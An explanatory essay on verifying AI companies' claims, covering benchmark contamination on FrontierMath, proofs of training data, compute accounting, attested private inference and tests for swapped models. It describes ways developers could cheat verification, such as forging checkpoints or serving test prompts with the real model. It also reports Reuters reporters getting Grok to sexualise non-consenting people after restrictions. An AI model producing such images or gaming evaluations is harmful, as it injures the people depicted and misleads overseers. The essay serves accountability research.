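The makers of a benchmark can create a control group in advance by keeping some questions secret. FrontierMath is a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI has the problems and solutions except for a held-out set of 50. OpenAI's o3 model then set a record on the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed that only Epoch would use them.

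OpenAI had agreed, but only orally, not to train on the problems. It also said it had not used them to guide o3's development at all, which is a broader denial because a developer can benefit from test questions without training on them, for instance by releasing whichever version of a model scores best. When the arrangement became public, Epoch was still preparing the held-out set and could not yet use it to check either statement.

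If Epoch picks the held-out problems at random, they should be about as hard as the others. A model trained on the solutions OpenAI holds should then do better on the problems they solve than on the held-out ones.

Epoch later made this comparison for another OpenAI model in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the other 53. On Tier 4, a smaller set of harder problems, it solved 25% of the 28 that OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 that it didn't. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the Tier 4 difference is the opposite of what memorised solutions would produce. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an older model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved eight Tier 4 problems, five of which were held out from OpenAI.

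The result on the main set is much less informative. With only 53 held-out problems, a gap of ten percentage points is compatible with anything from no advantage to an advantage of about 25 points. The comparison would probably expose a developer that had trained its model to recite every solution, but it could easily miss one that had gained a few points.

The held-out problems are also only partly secret. On the main set, OpenAI has the text of all 290 problems and lacks only the solutions to the 53 held-out ones, which it could pay mathematicians to work out. Tier 4 is the only set where Epoch withholds both the text and the solutions of the held-out problems. To test a commercial model, Epoch also normally has to send the questions to the developer's computers. The questions then stay secret only if the developer doesn't keep them, which is another negative claim.

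A gap between a company's own score and an outsider's is weaker evidence of cheating than it may seem. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported 32% for its o3-mini model, while Epoch got 11%. Epoch suggested innocent explanations, including better software around the model, more computing time and a different selection of problems.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems. Some such errors could serve as accidental canaries. If an official solution was wrong in a way that no sensible calculation would produce, and a model gave exactly that wrong answer, this would be strong evidence that the model had been trained on the solution. A correct answer is much weaker evidence, because the model may have solved the problem itself.

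## Can a developer prove what a model was trained on?

Testing a finished model rarely shows that a developer left a file out of its training. The developer has much better evidence, including the training data, the code and copies of the weights from different stages, but it has to convince people who suspect that it forged these records. To show that they are genuine, it can let an inspector repeat part of the training or supply a mathematical proof. Both methods can show a good deal about which data produced one model. It is harder to prove that a developer has kept a promise not to train on someone's data, because the promise covers every model the developer has.

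### Proof-of-Learning

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning, which lets a developer show that it trained a model itself and didn't steal it. Developers routinely save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Under Proof-of-Learning, the developer gives the checkpoints and the training data to an inspector. The inspector repeats the training between a few pairs of checkpoints and accepts the record if the results roughly match.

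Other researchers soon found ways to cheat, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. A dishonest developer could pick starting weights already close to the finished model, or invent training examples that would push the weights from one made-up checkpoint to the next. Falsifying a modest share of the checkpoints also worked, because an inspector who can repeat only a tiny part of the training will probably miss them.

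Proof-of-Learning was designed to stop only cheaters who do less computing than the original training required. That limit makes sense for model thieves, who want to save money. But a developer hiding what it trained on has already paid for the training, and might be willing to spend more to disguise it.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi and colleagues therefore pose a harder problem, Proof-of-Training-Data, in which a developer must convince an inspector of exactly which data produced a set of weights. Their protocol has five steps.

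1. Before training, the developer puts every item in the dataset through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. It combines the fingerprints with a number of its own choice and hashes the result to get a seed.
2. The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the data, and which items the developer holds out of training for comparison.
3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints.
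4. It gives the inspector a transcript containing the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.
5. The inspector recalculates the seed, checks the starting weights, runs quick tests on every segment between two checkpoints, and repeats the training of any segment that looks suspicious.

The seed defeats invented examples. To design an example that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, a cheating developer needs to know what the weights will be when training reaches it. But changing even one bit of one item changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of the other items.

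The quick tests rely on a model being temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this memorisation by subtracting the model's loss on a passage from its average loss on held-out passages. If the held-out average is 3.0 and the passage has a loss of 2.8, its memorisation is 0.2. Memorisation peaks just after the model trains on a passage and then fades, so the inspector can check whether the peaks come in the order in which the developer claims the model saw the passages.

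An inspector can also use memorisation to detect data that the developer claims to have used but skipped. The inspector measures how much the model's memorisation of each item rose during a segment, then sets a threshold that 10% of held-out items fall below. Items the model trained on should rarely fall below it, while skipped items, like held-out ones, should do so about 10% of the time. If 5% of the claimed items fall below the threshold, up to half of the claimed items could be missing.

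The main experiments used a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 124 million weights, and the researchers also tested public models with up to a billion weights. Checking 1% of the data added about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any segments the inspector had to repeat. The tests exposed a transcript that switched from one training run to another partway through, even when a cheating developer made up intermediate checkpoints to smooth over the jump. They could also distinguish accurately reported segments from ones with just 5% of the data missing.

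### Catching data that the developer added

A developer that breaks a promise not to train on customers' data has added something to the training set and left it out of the transcript. The protocol is weakest at detecting such additions. The inspector can't test for memorisation without knowing which text to test, so the main warning sign is that the weights moved further than they should have. Checking for this worked when the researchers secretly added 50% more text to a segment, or 5% more when the addition was a different kind of text, computer code. A modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, and Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect copyright violations.

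Suspected training is easier to check when a customer has a particular file in mind. The inspector could test every checkpoint on that file and look for a sudden rise in memorisation. This should work better than membership inference on the finished model, which may have trained on much more text after seeing the file.

A developer might also hide a large change by secretly lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, or make small edits to the weights directly. The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the developer can't hash data that doesn't exist yet. This omission is serious because leading developers now rely on reinforcement learning to teach their models to reason.

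In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tried to catch hidden additions by recording every update to the weights. For each update, their software stores fingerprints of the data and the weights and links the entry to the previous one. It also replays a random 1% of the updates. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. It increased training time by at most 19% in a run that split the largest model's training across several chips. It reliably caught additions large enough to poison a model (change its behaviour by slipping in harmful examples), which the 2023 method did not.

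A single file is much harder to catch. If it entered training in one undeclared update, replaying 1% of the updates has a 1% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would require about 300 such updates. An inspector could replay more of the training, but that would take more computation. The method also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the recording software, even though it runs on the developer's own machines.

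### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With Proof-of-Training-Data, the inspector sees the developer's data, weights and code. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this disclosure, because it shows that someone did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about the inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes its dataset and starting weights without revealing them. For each training step, it then proves that the batch of examples came from the committed dataset and that training the old weights on that batch produces the new weights. Finally, it combines these proofs into one short proof that anyone can check.

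Each step's proof includes fingerprints of the weights before and after that step, so the developer can't insert an undeclared step between two declared ones. If the developer proves every step, even one secretly added file would almost certainly make the proof fail, whereas spot checks could miss it.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training take a lot of computing. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) explains that existing proof systems need exact arithmetic, whereas AI chips round their results. Developers therefore have to convert the model into a different number format, so the proof covers a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed.

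*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kaizen, which proves every step of training and was tested on an image recognition network. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with a form of fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describe systems that save time by not proving the training steps.

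| System | What it proves | Model size (weights) | Time to make the proof | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Every training step | 10 million | 22 minutes per step | Abbaszadeh and colleagues |
| VeriLoRA | A fine-tuning step | 13 billion | About 250 seconds per step | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
| ZKPROV | A link between changes in the weights and a signed description of a dataset | 8 billion | 0.8 to 1.5 seconds | Namazi and colleagues |
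| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on chosen text | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations | Liang and colleagues |

Kaizen's proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes a tenth of a second to check, however long the training lasted. Making the proof takes much longer, at 22 minutes per training step. At that rate, the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take 275 days, and that model is 12 times as large as Kaizen's. Liang and colleagues give a lower figure for Kaizen, about 15 minutes per step. Liu and Sharma say the system described in *zkDL* (2023) takes less than a second per update at the same model size, but they still consider such methods too slow to be practical.

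ZKPROV is fast because it proves much less. A trusted authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of a dataset. The developer then proves that it holds a valid signature and has correctly calculated how the weights changed, but not that training on that dataset caused the change. The formal security proof counts a claim as forged only if the authority never signed the description, so it doesn't rule out that a developer with a genuine signature also trained on other data. The timings are also unclear, since the paper's comparison with other systems lists 122 seconds. The paper doesn't give a proof size.

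zkLLMPoT doesn't prove what the training data was either, but it could supply the losses that a customer needs to test for planted random strings. The developer commits to its weights before it sees the strings, then proves the model's loss on each without disclosing the weights. At 131 seconds per string, 1,000 strings would take about 36 hours for a model with 13 billion weights. That seems affordable for an occasional audit, though a complete proof would take longer, since the timing covers only the main operations.

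Full proofs of training are far from practical for leading models. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, about 40,000 times as many as Kaizen's network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a large training run with existing techniques would multiply the computation required by about 500,000. At that rate, a 90-day run would take over 120,000 years on the same machines.

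Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues believe a different design could reduce the developer's extra cost to between 2% and 10%. The developer would publish fingerprints of its intermediate results during training, while devices installed by an auditor recorded fingerprints of the traffic between the developer's computers. The auditor would then pick steps at random, and the developer would have to prove samples of the calculations in them. Nobody has built this system. They estimate that a first deployable version would take about 36 months, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, and because it samples steps, it could miss a single dishonest one, as *Training Witnesses* can.

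### Proving that a file is absent

If a developer has proved that a model was trained on a committed dataset, the developer can use a sorted hash tree to prove, without publishing the dataset, that a given file is not in it.

For example, a developer might have a training set of eight files with four-digit fingerprints (real ones are far longer). In ascending order, the fingerprints are 0417, 1386, 2950, 3821, 5064, 6672, 7745 and 9108. The developer hashes them in neighbouring pairs to get four values, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes those together to get a single value, the root. It publishes the root before training.

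A customer's contract has the fingerprint 4490. If it were in the list, it would come between 3821 and 5064. The developer reveals those two entries, along with the values the customer needs to calculate the root from each. For 3821, these are the neighbouring entry 2950, the combined value for the first two entries, and the combined value for the last four. The customer gets the published root from both calculations. The calculations also show that the two entries are fourth and fifth in the list, so 4490 cannot be between them.

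This assumes that the list is in order. A dishonest developer could put 4490 at the end, after 9108, so somebody has to check the order of the whole list once, either by inspecting it or with a zero-knowledge proof. After that, the evidence that one file is missing takes up only about two kilobytes, even with ten billion files and full-length fingerprints.

Suppose the contract says "The fee is $5,000, payable in June", and someone deletes the comma after the amount. The meaning is the same, but the hash function produces an unrelated fingerprint, say 7745, which is the seventh entry in the list. The developer has trained on the whole contract except for one comma, yet its proof that the original file is absent is still valid.

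This can easily happen by accident, because developers clean text before training on it, such as by removing page headers or splitting up long documents. Removing all punctuation before hashing would solve the comma problem but wouldn't help with a reworded sentence. Developers could also hash short overlapping passages instead of whole files. Liu and Sharma's records support this kind of search, which would find long stretches of copied text but would also flag every contract that shares a standard clause.

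Finding near-duplicates requires a measure of similarity, and somebody has to choose the threshold. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that might help. The developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then choose further calculations, which could include a search for the training document most similar to the customer's, and the developer proves the results.

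No similarity measure can reliably identify translations and summaries, which may share almost no wording with the original. A note saying that a client pays $5,000 in June might come from the contract in question or from many others. Data generated by another model is even harder to trace, because practice questions based on the contract may not resemble it at all. To rule out such questions, the developer would need a record of which model wrote each one and what that model had been shown, and would also have to account for that model's training data.

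It may be more practical to prove that everything in the dataset came from an approved source. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* includes a record that ties the dataset to its sources and to the code that processed it. A contract with a missing comma would fail the check unless someone had approved it. But cryptography can't guarantee that the approvals are honest. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes a developer that can freely choose or forge the dataset it commits to, and notes that other work on proofs of training makes the same assumption.

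### The completeness gap

Even a perfect proof covers only one model. It can establish that model A was trained only on dataset A and that a customer's contract is not in dataset A, but it can't rule out that the developer also trained a model B on the contract (the completeness gap). The developer might use model B for research, sell it under another name, or use it to generate training data for model A's successor.

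The developer could also present the proof for model A while answering customers with model B. Proofs of inference can prevent this. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), they show that a particular answer came from a model the developer had committed to. They are still slow for large models, and attested hardware may do the same job with less overhead. But neither method would reveal a model that the developer kept private.

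A developer might eventually be able to prove that a particular model was not trained on your files. That would not prove the broader promise "We do not train on your data", which covers everything the company does with its computers, including any safety classifiers it trains.

### Accounting for all the computation

In principle, an inspector could rule out a secret model by accounting for everything the developer's chips did. If the declared work filled all the available time, there would be none left to train another model. Researchers have developed this idea mainly for treaties that would limit very large training runs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that inspectors could verify many such agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware.

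*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices on the network record the traffic between chips, the developer commits to its records in advance, and inspectors repeat a random sample of the work on isolated computers. The records could identify every calculation by a model and distinguish training from ordinary use. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a less intrusive check. It argues that ordinary use of a model is naturally compartmentalised, but that training a leading model cannot be. Inspectors could check whether a data centre's work is compartmentalised without learning anything confidential.

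A large training run is hard to hide from such a system. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and accounts for 98% of their time over a year. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the missing 2% is about two-thirds of the computing used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, so an inspector would have good reason to ask what it was for.

Training on a customer's files takes far less computation. Training requires roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on a million tokens, enough for several long books, would take one of those chips about two minutes. No plausible accounting of 100,000 chips would be precise enough to detect that. Compute accounting can therefore support a company's claim that it has no secret leading model, but not a claim that it never trained a model on a particular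 contract.

The inspector also has to know about every chip. In a discussion of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a critic points out that the scheme fails if a developer can build data centres the inspector doesn't know about. The author agrees, and considers the solutions more political than technical. A developer could also rent chips from another company or pay a contractor to do the training.

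Such thorough accounting would expose much of what developers keep secret, because the traffic between chips can reveal how a developer designs and trains its models. Zero-knowledge proofs don't automatically solve this. As *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, they usually hide the data and weights but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues try to keep the procedure private too.

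Customers would also lose some privacy. To confirm that a computer was answering questions and not training a model, an inspector might need to repeat the calculation, which would require the developer to keep the customer's question. A company that has promised to delete conversations immediately couldn't allow this check without breaking that promise.

One way to limit the exposure is to let software do the inspecting. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, based on code that each side can examine in advance. Such code can report only the agreed result, whereas a human inspector may remember everything. Simple code would not be enough to search for summaries or translations of a contract, which takes more judgement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that AI systems could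 examine the sensitive data and release only a harmless conclusion, and estimates that this is one to four years away. It also warns that a model capable enough for the work may not be trustworthy, and that such models would need to be much harder to manipulate.

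## Can a running service prove that it keeps no data?

A chatbot has to read a question to answer it, so encryption alone can't stop the company that runs it from keeping a copy. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, researchers generally have no way to check a cloud AI service's promise not to log certain data, and a routine software update could start the logging by accident. Apple, Google and Meta have since built services meant to make the promise checkable.

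All three rely on two technologies. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. In remote attestation, the hardware sends a distant user a signed statement of which software it is running. Together they can prove much about what handles a request, but someone still has to check whether that software keeps any data.

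### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks WhatsApp to summarise 200 unread messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them, but the phone isn't powerful enough to run a large model. The phone therefore sends the messages to a service called Private Processing. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper last updated in October 2026, describes what happens next.

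1. The server's AMD processor contains a unique secret. It combines this with the version numbers of its firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) to derive a signing key, which AMD certifies. A valid signature shows that the report came from a genuine AMD chip with acceptable firmware. The user has to trust AMD's design, its manufacturing and its care of its own master key.
2. When the protected part of the server starts up, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software loaded into it. That software then checks the fingerprints of whatever it loads next, including the model. The user has to trust that nothing important escapes measurement.
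3. The phone sends a random number, and the chip signs a report that covers the fingerprints, the random number and a newly created encryption key. The random number shows that the report is fresh, and the new key ties it to this connection. The user has to trust that nobody has extracted a signing key from an approved chip.
4. The phone checks that Cloudflare, an outside internet company, has entered the software's fingerprint in a log. Meta therefore can't run a secret version without leaving a record. But Meta acknowledges that this is a simple log without a hash tree, which would make a deleted entry detectable, so the user has to trust Cloudflare.
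5. The phone encrypts the messages so that only the attested server can read them. While Meta's systems choose that server, a relay run by another company, Fastly, hides the phone's internet address, which makes it hard to steer one person's messages to a compromised machine. The user has to trust the WhatsApp app, which performs all these checks and which Meta wrote.
6. The server returns a summary and discards the messages. Its software has no database, and it clears the model's working memory after each request. If the user asks a follow-up question, the phone has to send the earlier conversation again.

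The first five steps don't prove the sixth. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026), which asks whether Apple could prove that it doesn't use certain images for learning, points out that attestation certifies only which program is running. A program that saved every message could produce an equally valid attestation. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) notes that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to forget, so deletion depends on the software. Someone has to read that software and conclude that it deletes the data.

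### How Apple and Google do it

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The user's device checks the attestation, as in WhatsApp, and sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Apple runs the log, but nobody can remove an entry without being detected.

Apple has also taken precautions against accidental storage. The server deletes the data when it finishes a request. Each time it restarts, it generates a new random key for encrypting its disk, which makes anything that a fault left there unreadable. Apple left out the remote access tools that administrators normally use to fix servers, because someone repairing a machine could copy users' data from it.

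Google's Private AI Compute has a different chain of trust. The user's phone encrypts its request to a long-lived key held by a Google system called Keystore. Keystore decrypts only for servers that have a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages jobs across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation, so the phone relies on Google to have checked Google's own software.

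*Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) for the security firm NCC Group, concluded that Google's system gives users strong protection against a rogue employee but not against the company itself. Data could reach outsiders if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so", for example by having Borg Prime issue a fraudulent token to altered software. The reviewers consider this unavoidable, because whoever designs the hardware could always build in a leak. Computing on encrypted data would solve the problem, but it is millions of times too slow for a modern model.

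They are right about hardware, but a fraudulent token would be much easier to produce than a sabotaged chip, and no user's phone would detect the fraud. Apple would have to enter the altered software in its public log before any iPhone would connect to it.

### What outsiders can inspect and rebuild

A fingerprint in a log is useful only if someone can examine the software it belongs to. Ideally, the company publishes the source code, the human-readable version of a program, and outsiders compile it and get the same fingerprint, which shows that the code they read is the code the server runs. Some components already allow this. Intel publishes the source code of the software behind its trusted execution environment and lets others reproduce the build, according to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024).

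None of the three services fully meets it. Apple publishes every program in compiled form, which experts can analyse only slowly, and lets researchers run the software on their own Macs. But Apple releases source code for only some components, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. It also offers a reward of up to $1 million for demonstrating a serious remote attack. Meta promises compiled programs to "eligible researchers" but keeps its models and system prompts (its standing instructions to the models) private. Trail of Bits, a security firm that Meta let examine WhatsApp's system, reports in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that fully rebuilding the server images "remains challenging".

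Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) called published fingerprints a first step and said the company planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations later. The table shows Google's position as of November 2025.

| | Apple | Google | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the attestation | The user's device | Google's own systems | The user's phone |
| Who keeps the software log | Apple | Google | Cloudflare |
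| Who can verify the software | Anyone, in compiled form | Auditors whom Google admits | Researchers whom Meta accepts |
| Can outsiders rebuild all of it? | No, some source code is missing | No | Not fully |
| Source | Apple | Anderson and colleagues | Meta; Trail of Bits |

Companies can also run software before they publish it. Apple allows itself up to 90 days between logging a release and publishing it, and Meta may hold back a program for a similar period if it contains a security fix that other companies haven't released yet. A dishonest update could run for weeks before anyone outside the company could read it. The log is a strong deterrent because it would preserve the evidence, but it couldn't recover messages that the update had already exposed.

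### What the reviewers found

Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious, in WhatsApp's service before it launched. One was that the server loaded some configuration settings after the processor had measured the software. A malicious employee could have used a setting to load extra code that copied every message to another computer, and the attestation would still have looked valid.

Another fault was that reports contained no random number from the phone. An attacker who broke into one protected server once could have saved its report and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and kept presenting the old report to users. Meta fixed both faults. In all, it resolved 16 of the problems completely and four partly, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits blames the implementation, not the basic idea, but expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

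Anderson and colleagues spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's service and reported 11 findings, none of which they rated above medium risk. They did not examine the AMD-based platform underneath the service or the phone apps that use it. Some of their evidence was second-hand. To check that a crashing program doesn't save its memory, which could contain users' data, they watched over a shared screen while Google's staff crashed three programs. Nothing was saved, but the crash tool displayed the programs' error messages. Google replied that its software strips users' data from these messages, which the reviewers could not verify.

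Error messages are probably the most likely way for a well-meaning company to keep data by mistake. Apple and Meta both allow only approved kinds of log entries to leave the protected server. Meta also includes the log filter in the measured software, so the company can't secretly loosen the rules.

Apple also commissioned an audit of how it prepares servers for Private Cloud Compute. The accounting firm EY (2026) concluded that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. The audit didn't cover physical security at the three outside companies that house some of the servers, and EY gave no opinion on the AI services themselves. Only Apple, its business customers and members of one of its research programmes may rely on the report. An ordinary iPhone owner must agree not to rely on it before reading it.

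### When the operator owns the machines

In 2025 several academic teams showed that someone who can open a server can defeat its protections. Their attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, used inexpensive devices placed between the processor and its memory to observe or manipulate the encrypted data passing through. In some cases the teams recovered the keys that sign attestations, even from fully updated machines. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected computer look like a protected server running approved software, and a phone that trusts the key will encrypt its messages to that computer.

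Intel and AMD replied that they don't design these products to stop physical attacks. Trail of Bits notes that AMD's protections don't fully cover advanced physical attacks. The security blog Unmitigated Risk (2026), whose writer supports the technology, complained in April that the list of its vulnerabilities grows every year.

The makers' position is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers from a cloud company. The hospital mainly fears hackers and dishonest technicians, and it can expect the cloud company to guard the building. The position is much less reassuring for WhatsApp's users. Meta makes the promise to them but also owns the servers and guards the building, so it would be best placed to carry out the attack that the makers have excluded.

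Meta restricts which processors the phone will accept and logs their identities, so a key stolen from another AMD chip shouldn't work. But this doesn't protect users if Meta attacks one of its own approved chips. Meta also doesn't claim to protect users if someone colludes with its hardware suppliers.

Apple says its design accounts for attackers with physical access. It photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it, fits a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the server reaches the data centre. It also routes requests so that an attacker who controls a few servers can't choose whose data they receive.

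Random routing gives a dissident good protection from targeted government spying, but it does little to back up a promise not to train on users' data, because a company that wanted training data wouldn't care whose messages it got. If the company tampered with 1% of its servers, it would receive roughly 1% of all requests, which for a popular service could be millions a day.

In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, so the company making the promise no longer owns all the machines. Apple said in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it alone would approve the software and that it would keep a tamper-evident record of every server. For components that could leak users' data, the attestation depends on hardware from at least two independent makers. Google Cloud says the two companies also developed open-source software for the host machines, so outsiders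 can inspect that code.

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* objects that users now have to trust more suppliers and more firmware. That is a real drawback, but it seems worth accepting, since faking an attestation would now mean defeating two companies' hardware and Google would have little reason to help Apple deceive its customers. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer, so the earliest users had less protection than the full design provides.

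### How this differs from a zero-retention contract

Most business customers who want a provider to keep no data get only a contractual promise of zero data retention. The provider agrees not to store prompts or answers once it has responded. The customer can sue if it discovers that the provider broke the agreement, but nothing in the service helps it detect a violation.

A provider can also withdraw the promise, as Anthropic did for its strongest models in June 2026. A court can override a deletion policy, as one did in 2025 when it ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. While fighting the order, OpenAI wrote that it planned to encrypt private conversations so that they would be inaccessible "even [to] OpenAI", as quoted in *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. If Apple or Meta received such an order, it would have to install different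 software to save new conversations, and that software's fingerprint would have to appear in the log.

A contract, though, can also apply to backups, subcontractors and support staff, whereas attestation covers only what happens inside the protected servers. For example, if a WhatsApp user's question requires a web search, the model writes up to five queries of up to 100 characters each and sends them unencrypted to Meta, which passes them to a search company. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, and users can view the queries or turn searching off, but a query can still contain a name and a diagnosis. Apple's protections also don't cover requests that an iPhone passes to ChatGPT.

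Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) observed that Apple's claim to retain nothing can hold only if Apple uses the servers to run models and not to train them, because training leaves traces of the data in the weights. Apple originally said that no data would remain in any form after a response. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a new entry in Apple's security guide for an agent that handles conversations "with bounded cross-request state". This implies that the server keeps some data from one request to the next, at least while the conversation lasts, which may be harmless but doesn't quite match the original promise.

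Keeping no data also makes it harder for a provider to notice misuse of its model, which is one reason providers don't offer zero retention to everyone.

### Has the provider swapped the model?

Customers also trust a provider to run the model they are paying for. The provider could save money by substituting a smaller model or storing the weights less precisely, and the answers may look much the same. Attestation could show which model is running, because the weights have a fingerprint too. WhatsApp's server already includes the model's fingerprint in its evidence. But Meta keeps the model private, so outsiders can use the fingerprint to detect that the model has changed, but not to judge its quality.

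Without attestation, a customer can compare answers statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data plausibly came from the same source. The tester sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers from each. Models choose their words partly at random, so even identical models will give different answers. The test therefore checks whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source.

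For example, suppose two answers from the provider match at 40% of character positions on average, as do two answers from the trusted copy, but an answer from the provider matches one from the trusted copy at only 34%. The test adds the two within-source figures and subtracts twice the cross-source figure, giving 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.12. For identical models, the result should be close to zero. To judge whether 0.12 could be chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates. If only five shuffles in 1,000 give 0.12 or more, the models probably differ.

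With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against various alterations to a model. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. A software fault or an undisclosed safety filter could also change the answers, so this doesn't show that 11 companies cheated. Some of the other 20 services could still be using altered models, because the test misses nearly a quarter of typical alterations.

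The test requires a trusted copy, so it works for models that anyone can download but not directly for Claude or GPT. Claude and GPT customers can compare answers from month to month, which reveals a change but not whether the original model was the right one. A dishonest provider could also recognise test prompts and answer only those with the real model, or substitute a cheaper model for a small share of requests. Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests based only on text are weak against such tactics. Access to the model's probabilities for each word helps, but many providers don't supply them, and the researchers suggest trusted execution environments as a stronger remedy.

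Detecting a change in a service doesn't establish the reason for it. In August and September 2025, users who noticed worse answers from Anthropic's models suspected the company of reducing quality because of demand, which it had said it never does. That September, Anthropic published an account attributing the problem to three overlapping faults. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers. The other two corrupted the choice of words, so Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in English answers.

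If this account is accurate, users correctly noticed that quality had declined, but Anthropic had not lowered it deliberately and its denial was true. A statistical test could have confirmed the decline, but only the company's internal records could show whether it was deliberate. Anthropic also said that its evaluations had missed the problem and that its privacy rules had slowed the investigation by limiting which conversations engineers could read.

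## Can testing show that a model does not or cannot do something?

Anyone with an account can test what a chatbot writes or draws, without seeing the company's records or servers. If every output is harmless, the value of that result depends on how many prompts the tester tried and how the tester chose them.

### Grok after the January restrictions

In early January 2026, X users were getting xAI's chatbot Grok to undress real people in photographs. On January 14, X said it had "implemented technological measures" to stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, according to Desmarais in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*.

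Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, tested Grok after the announcement. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes their method. They gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They told Grok that the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. In some prompts they added that the person was shy or had suffered abuse.

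Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, published on February 3, reports that Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts between January 14 and 16. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts in a second round on January 27 and 28. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined identical or nearly identical requests. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies" to the reporters and had not answered their detailed questions by publication.

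The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything. With so few prompts, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in ten. Neither figure estimates how often Grok makes such images for ordinary users, since the reporters were trying to get them. But safeguards are meant to stop people who try, so the reporters' 45 successes are enough to show that Grok's safeguards didn't work.

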